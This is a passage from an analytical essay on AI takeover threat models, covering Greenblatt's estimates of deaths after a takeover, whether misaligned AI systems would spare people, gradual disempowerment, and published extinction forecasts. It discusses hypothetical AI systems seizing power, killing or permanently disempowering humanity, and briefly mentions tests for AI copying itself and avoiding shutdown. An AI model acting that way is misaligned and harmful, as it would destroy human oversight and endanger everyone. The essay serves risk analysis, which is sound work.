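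Soares answered that his post was only about complete indifference. He believes that making an AI system care about people even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about whether powerful systems would be indifferent, and much less about what an indifferent system would do. The key question is whether much more capable successors would keep any concern for people that today's models have.

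### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that after a takeover, keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The systems would give up well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control.

Greenblatt nevertheless puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, and expects about half of all people to die on average. By extinction he means that the takeover causes everyone's death within 300 years. He also counts a person as dead if an AI system changes them into a very different person without their consent. These figures are personal guesses, from what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

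| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI systems that actively want to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough, which leaves a 68% chance that people are spared. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth over a thousandth of the systems' resources, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. This raises the chance that people are spared to 72%. Because the systems might also not want to expand quickly, he ends with a 25% chance that a large share of people die. He also estimates a 15% chance of extinction but gives no separate calculation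 for it.

AI systems might want to kill people because people feature so heavily in their training that the systems could develop strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because a system that reflected on its goals would probably settle on less specific ones.

Deaths from the takeover itself depend on how powerful the systems are. A system only slightly stronger than humanity might kill most people to make sure of winning, and failed attempts could kill many too. But a system might avoid killing people while it still needed human allies. The figures in the last row assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

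The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. That adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity. This average covers very different outcomes, including many in which nearly everyone survives.

Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. In the comments, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%, apparently from that cause alone.

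His estimates rely heavily on trade. Another civilisation that cared about people might reward an AI system for keeping them alive. This could be an alien civilisation that the system meets later, or one it never meets. Some philosophers think even parties who can never communicate could strike a bargain, known as acausal trade, if each could predict what the other would do in return.

In the same comments, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AI systems would have their own reasons to care about people enough to spare them. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give them enough reason, as long as they took acausal trade seriously and nobody offered them more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original 85%. One reader put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%. The table applies Greenblatt's 20% allowance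 for failure to each of these figures.

| Assumption | Chance of a motive to spare people | Chance that expansion spares them |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's original figure | 85% | 68% |
| Greenblatt's later figure for caring, without trade | 35% | 28% |
| The sceptical reader's figure | 10–15% | 8–12% |

Sparing people takes an equally tiny amount of resources in every row. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's view of the resources required but doubts that aliens would compensate the system for sparing people should be much more pessimistic than he is.

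### When a slight motive is not enough

A slight motive to spare people might fail if the system is impatient. Greenblatt thinks it could fail if a month's delay made the system lose much more than one part in a million of what it values. A system that valued each year 5% less than the one before would lose about 0.4% by waiting a month, about 4,000 times that threshold.

Greenblatt adds that impatient systems would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people. This is less reassuring if people hand over control gradually, because such systems could then come to run the economy without planning a takeover. Companies often discount future income by 5% a year or more, and AI systems built to meet company targets might be similarly impatient.

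An AI system might also never act on its preference. Every director of a building firm might want a rare beetle to survive, and the firm might still build on the beetle's last meadow because nobody was assigned to check for beetles. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. He thinks AI systems carrying out a massive expansion might do better.

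The remaining exception is competition. If many AI systems were competing with one another and could not coordinate, any system that tried to keep people alive might lose a substantial share of its resources.

### Does caring a little mean spending a little?

Some readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doubted that a slight preference for keeping people alive would lead an AI system to devote any resources to it. One gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI system might likewise prefer a world with people in it, other things being equal, and still prefer to use every galaxy it could reach for something else.

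Another reader gives a made-up example in which an AI system loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars. It would therefore spare humanity if that meant giving up the Sun, or even a million suns. But it would kill everyone if sparing them caused a delay that put a galaxy of 100 billion stars out of reach, even though that galaxy might be only a billionth of what it could have.

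Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which a system is willing to give up a small fraction of its resources, however large those resources are. He thinks people often care in this way. He says even people who mostly judge actions by their total benefit probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics answered that people think like this because they are bad at grasping large numbers, and that a superintelligent system would not be.

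Human behaviour shows that such preferences are possible, but people have never had the chance to trade a planet for a galaxy. Yudkowsky similarly points out that nobody has ever offered the universe to people who seem unambitious.

Arnault's behaviour supports both sides. One reader of Yudkowsky's post noted that he has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare something for other people would have been right. But he chose the causes, and Christiano's argument works only if an AI system chooses to spend resources on human survival and cares enough to spend as much as it requires. Another reader pointed out that a system willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival would not buy them a home in space once it had begun taking the Earth apart.

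Even a system that used some of its resources to help people might not give them what they wanted. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a small preference for people would mix with the system's other preferences. The system might edit people to suit its own tastes. It might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction, or decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

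This objection gives more reason to doubt that people would have a good future than that they would survive. If an AI system kept people in a small, dull habitat under the moral rules of the 2020s, they would still be alive. Greenblatt also thinks it plausible that a system would respect what existing people want, including their wish not to be altered. But a system that granted every wish might not keep people alive for long, and by his definition, a person would count as dead if a system altered them drastically enough.

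### Restraint without a takeover

Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. But if humans lost influence gradually, many companies and governments would still be competing. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover, and the same pressure could exist without a takeover.

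Suppose 100 automated companies each double in size every year, and one stops growing for a month to protect people. It ends up about 6% smaller than its rivals, and the gap never closes if they all keep growing at the same rate. If the companies double every month, it ends up half their size. But if all 100 pause for a month, none falls behind, and together they lose only the tiny share that Christiano describes. A rule that binds every company could therefore require very little sacrifice, even when no company could show restraint alone and stay competitive.

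Competition might also protect people. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an indifferent system that wants zinc that people own. Suppose the system gains 5 by buying the zinc and 10 by stealing it, but loses 5 if it steals the zinc and is punished. People would lose 8 from the theft. If they would lose only 6 by punishing the system, they will punish it, so the system does better to buy. If they would lose 12 by punishing it, they will put up with the theft, so the system steals.

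Thompson then considers cases in which people have progressively less power. If they cannot punish the system but can move to a rival, it has a reason to take less so that they stay. If there are no rivals, a patient system will leave them enough to keep producing, much as a secure dictator taxes his subjects instead of ruining them. Even a system with no long-term interest in people cannot steal what they have not yet made. If they threaten to produce only what they need to live, it may have to pay them in advance. The worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor move to a rival, and the system is short-sighted.

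Apart from punishment, these protections work only while people produce something the system wants. Once their work is no longer needed, rivals have no reason to attract them, and threatening to stop working no longer protects them. Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to the idea that trade would save people. A country that is better at producing everything can still gain from trading with a less productive one, but this does not mean that people's work is worth more than the land they live on. If someone's work earns an AI company $20 a day, and solar panels on the land that feeds and houses them would earn $30, the company would earn more by taking the land if it could get away with it.

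Whether an indifferent system could kill people for their resources without serious consequences depends on how much power people still have. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky's post, objected that people would fight back and that the killer might also have to overcome the laws and customs that protect them. Those obstacles would be negligible for a system that had already seized all power, but could be large for one company among many in a country with a working police force.

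Greenblatt's figure of a billionth is a share of everything AI systems might eventually control across many galaxies. Growing enough wheat for everyone, at the yield assumed earlier, would take about 2.4% of the world's land, and people also need water, homes and a tolerable climate. If AI systems ran an economy confined to the Earth and looked only a few years ahead, sparing people would therefore take a share of their resources millions of times larger than Greenblatt's figure.

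People who still owned part of that economy could cover the cost themselves. In the earlier example, where solar panels drove up farm rents, enough bread for one person cost about $500 a year. At that price, feeding eight billion people would cost $4 trillion a year, or about 0.03% of the output of an economy a hundred times the size of today's. People who received 1% of that output could pay the bill almost thirty times over, if the state still protected their property and they were willing to feed those who owned nothing.

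If people still governed, they could also reserve the farmland by law. The law would apply to every company in the country, so obeying it would not put any of them at a disadvantage to a domestic rival. Foreign rivals could still gain an advantage, but the law would cost the country only the value of the land it reserved.

### Shelters, the Earth and control

Greenblatt suggests that an AI system could keep people alive in shelters by expanding at full speed until it was able to build the shelters, pausing while it moved everyone in, and then resuming its expansion. He thinks this would probably take less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact and growing mainly in space would delay the system by less than three years, and probably less than one. He expects that delay to reduce its long-run resources by only about a billionth.

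Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the system's resources. Greenblatt counts this as death unless people consent or would accept it on reflection. He agreed with a reader that copies the system stored but never ran would also be dead. A system that cared only slightly about people might choose whichever option satisfied its preference with the fewest resources, so it could save humanity and still let the oceans boil.

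A system that also cared about whales and chimpanzees would have a reason to preserve more of the Earth. But one reader noted that the whole plan would take far more resources if it included saving the animals and the ecosystems they depend on. A slight preference might no longer be enough to motivate it.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AI systems with even minimal concern for people would not let them die out or treat them badly, because ensuring their survival would take a trivial share of the systems' resources. The same concern would not lead the systems to give people an equal say over the future. Greenblatt estimates that permanently giving humanity a whole star would be a far smaller sacrifice for the systems than the initial delay, but people living around that star would still have no influence over what happened elsewhere. Christiano's objection therefore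 gives us reason to doubt extinction but little reason to doubt permanent disempowerment.

People without control would also depend on the AI systems continuing to care about them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that this would last indefinitely if the systems are competent and coordinated enough to keep their successors' values from drifting. If there were instead a 0.1% chance each year that the systems stopped caring about people, the chance of this happening within 300 years would be about 26%, and people who had lost all control could do nothing to stop it.

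## Estimates of how likely the outcome is

Few people have published a probability that small harms from misaligned AI will gradually add up to human extinction. Most estimates are of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use the term to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation, and nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds. A p(doom) also usually combines sudden takeovers with slow decline, so it doesn't give a separate probability for slow decline.

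Some forecasts are more specific. Andrew Critch gives his own figures for fast and slow extinction in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 study in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks exploring why they disagreed. The institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whose views on catastrophes appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the experts' answers with those of four leading AI models. Group figures are medians.

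| Forecaster | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Extinction after people gradually cede control to AI | Last deaths mostly between 2040 and 2050 | 50% |
| Critch | Extinction after people lose control of one of the first human-level AI systems | Mostly before 2040 | 35% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
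| Worried group, 2023 | A wider set of severe harms from AI | Next 1,000 years | 40% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | A wider set of severe harms from AI | Next 1,000 years | 30% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 5% |
| AI models, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 12.3% |

### Critch's 50%

Critch counts an extinction as gradual only if people kept control of the first human-level systems, so his two figures don't overlap and add up to an 85% chance of extinction. They also imply that if humanity gets through the arrival of those systems, which he thinks is 65% likely, it has a 77% chance of dying out afterwards (50 ÷ 65).

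He is pessimistic partly because of what he calls successionism, a willingness to accept machines as humanity's successors even if people die out. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans, and to gain power by doing so until they die too. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, perhaps up to 10%, already feel this way. The AI systems in his account could perfectly obey such people, so someone who accepted the full 50% could attribute only part of it to misaligned AI.

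A reader commenting on another copy of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* objected that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. These people would mainly need to agree that extinction was coming and on how to prevent it. Like Davidson, the reader thought they would have years to use AI to help them do this. For Critch's figure to be right, that help must arrive too late, or a small minority must gain enough power to ignore everyone else.

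Critch's dates also depend on human-level AI arriving early. In 2024 he gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before the end of 2029. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and expects this to happen in 2050 if it happens at all. The definition covers only mainly non-physical work, and a machine economy would also need capable robots. If the experts are right, Critch's dates are probably decades too early, though the process he describes could still happen later.

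In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment. Applying that ratio to Critch's 35% for early loss of control would give a 3.5% chance of disempowerment, rather than death. Critch, by contrast, considers the slow route more likely than the fast one. Davidson's ratio excludes the scenario with slightly misaligned AI, which he finds more plausible but does not put a number on.

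### Forecasts for the next thousand years

The institute's 2023 study is unusual because its questions cover a period long enough for small harms to accumulate over centuries. The two groups' estimates of the risk by 2100 began 25 percentage points apart and were still 20 points apart after eight weeks. A collapse counted as unrecoverable only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which people are rich and numerous but have no power.

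Over a thousand years, the groups nearly agreed on the likelihood of a wider set of harms, which included extinction, the loss of half the population through misalignment, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' estimate was 30%. A constant yearly risk of about 0.036% would produce that figure. It would also add up to 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times the 0.12% they gave for extinction or collapse by then. Some of the difference must come from the wider set of outcomes, and the sceptics may also have expected the danger to be greater in later centuries.

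The groups also differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. They took this to mean AI having at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The worried group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A process lasting centuries therefore fits the sceptics' expectations better than the worried group's. But an abrupt disaster in 2700 would also count towards the 30%, so the figure doesn't show that the sceptics expected harms to accumulate.

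According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups disagreed partly about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics were also less willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, and the argument for slow extinction has many.

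These medians do not represent experts in general, because the institute chose participants who disagreed strongly. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. One reader of the results, whose views were otherwise close to the worried group's, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

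Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a fuller case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise them first. They expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, with people remaining in control. That would give courts and legislatures time to deal with problems one by one. Their argument is a good objection to Critch's dates, but a weaker one to the idea that harms could build up over centuries, because slow adoption also gives those harms more time.

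### What the 2026 panel did and did not forecast

The expert panel's 5% estimate depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If by then it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, the median estimate is 10%. Forecasters on both sides thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

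Even the 10% figure is for an event that could leave more than seven billion people alive. The question also misses some slow routes. If low birth rates shrank the population from eight billion to a thousand over 2,000 years, there might never be a five-year period with enough deaths to count. It also would not count if humans permanently lost control but lived comfortably.

The same experts give a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, most often through cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. They give a 2% chance of a catastrophe on the larger scale by then. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity, but a harm that never caused a disaster would not prompt rules this way.

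The panel's closest question to a gradual loss of influence was about democracy. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. That would fit Davidson's prediction that power will pass to a few people, since an authoritarian state still has human rulers.

Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed. The suspension didn't meet the terms of the question because Anthropic had already released the models. It shows that a government can act quickly against a particular model, but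 preventing slow harm might require restricting thousands of systems that seem to work well.

### The claim in five steps

Sienicki and Sienicki propose examining such claims by dividing a route into transitions and asking what could stop each one, rather than starting from a single number. In gradual disempowerment, AI systems first take over important decisions, people's influence over events then weakens, and finally people lose every realistic way to restore it. Anyone who argues that this leads to extinction must also explain why nobody would survive.

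They assign no probabilities. The figures below are invented and cover one slow route to extinction over 300 years. Each percentage is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier ones have, and the "So far" columns show the product of the chances up to that step. Someone who doubts most of the argument might choose the cautious figures, and someone who finds it convincing might choose the pessimistic ones.

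| Step | Cautious | So far | Pessimistic | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes most economic and political decisions | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| The systems give human welfare little or no weight | 20% | 10% | 70% | 63% |
| Nobody restores human control while it is still possible | 20% | 2% | 70% | 44% |
| Machine industry makes the whole Earth unliveable | 10% | 0.2% | 50% | 22% |
| The systems keep nobody alive in shelters or elsewhere | 20% | 0.04% | 60% | 13% |

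The two answers differ by a factor of about 330, although the estimates for each step differ by at most a factor of five. Two people could find each other's estimate for every step fairly reasonable and still disagree about the total as much as the sceptics and the worried group did in 2023.

After the third step, people have permanently lost control to systems that don't care about them. This loss of control is 50 times as likely as extinction in the cautious set and about three times as likely in the pessimistic set. The five steps would have to average about 95% each to reach the 77% implied by Critch's figures.

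### Why multiplying can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. People often estimate each step separately, which can make the total far too low when the steps share a cause.

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of future. In one, competition between countries is fierce and each of five steps has a 90% chance. In the other, countries cooperate and each step has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and the chance of all five is 30%, because fierce competition makes all of them likely at once. Multiplying the five 50% chances together would give only 3%. If the first step happens, competition is probably fierce, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. Each later step has about a 90% chance if the ones before it have happened.

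Dividing the same story into more steps can also lower the estimate. A person who tends to say 80% for any step that sounds plausible will get 33% from five steps but 11% from ten.

A low probability for one route can also understate the overall risk, because there may be other routes. Famine could follow a collapse like the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario, or a war between automated armies could spread. If five routes each had a 2% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 9.6%. If all five depended on the same failure and always happened together, it would be 2%. Shared causes therefore lower the chance that at least one of several routes happens, even though they raise the chance that every step in a single route does.

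MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more if the 18 risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they all had the same trigger. These catastrophes would not necessarily be on the scale of human extinction, since the survey counted any outcome with more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

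Small harms can add up to extinction only if nothing else kills everyone first. A sudden takeover that killed everyone in 2035, for example, would rule out extinction from harms that might have accumulated until 2300. The estimated probability of slow extinction should therefore fall as the estimated risk of an early takeover rises, unless the same conditions make both more likely.

### The record of AI forecasts

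Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median prediction from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

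Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were close on several tests, including a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first estimated the actual pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at about 75%.

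These results concern test scores and other things measurable within a year or two. The slow route depends much more on how governments, companies and families respond to AI, and the record of forecasts about that is short and mixed. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion a year in July. Customers have therefore taken up AI faster than expected, even though the economy as a whole has changed little.

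If someone concludes from Todd's findings that progress will be rapid, they have a reason to move their estimate from the expert panel's 5% towards its 10%. The findings give much less reason to accept Critch's 85%, which depends on how people would use powerful AI and whether they would stop others from misusing it. Forecasters have no track record on most such questions. For example, 58% of the panel's experts expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, while 39% of the public expect it to make them worse, but nobody can check either prediction yet.

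AI forecasters may do better. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well AI forecasters handle less ordinary questions, including what would happen if some other event occurred first. Four leading models gave probabilities from 1.5% to 7.5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, which are much closer together than the 0.12% and 20% that the two human groups gave in 2023. But the models may have learned from many of the same essays and surveys, in which case their agreement would add little evidence.

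New evidence will not settle the disagreement quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring its sceptical and worried groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Even a century without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for the sceptics. Someone who in 2023 thought the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the worried group's 20% equally likely to be right should then raise their confidence in the sceptics only from 50% to 56%.

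One of the sceptics thought the dispute should hardly affect policy, because a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance. This argument is reasonable for inexpensive precautions, such as keeping enough trained people to run a power grid by hand. It is less convincing for a country deciding whether to give up most of the benefits of AI, since the country would want to know whether the risk was closer to 0.04% or 13%.
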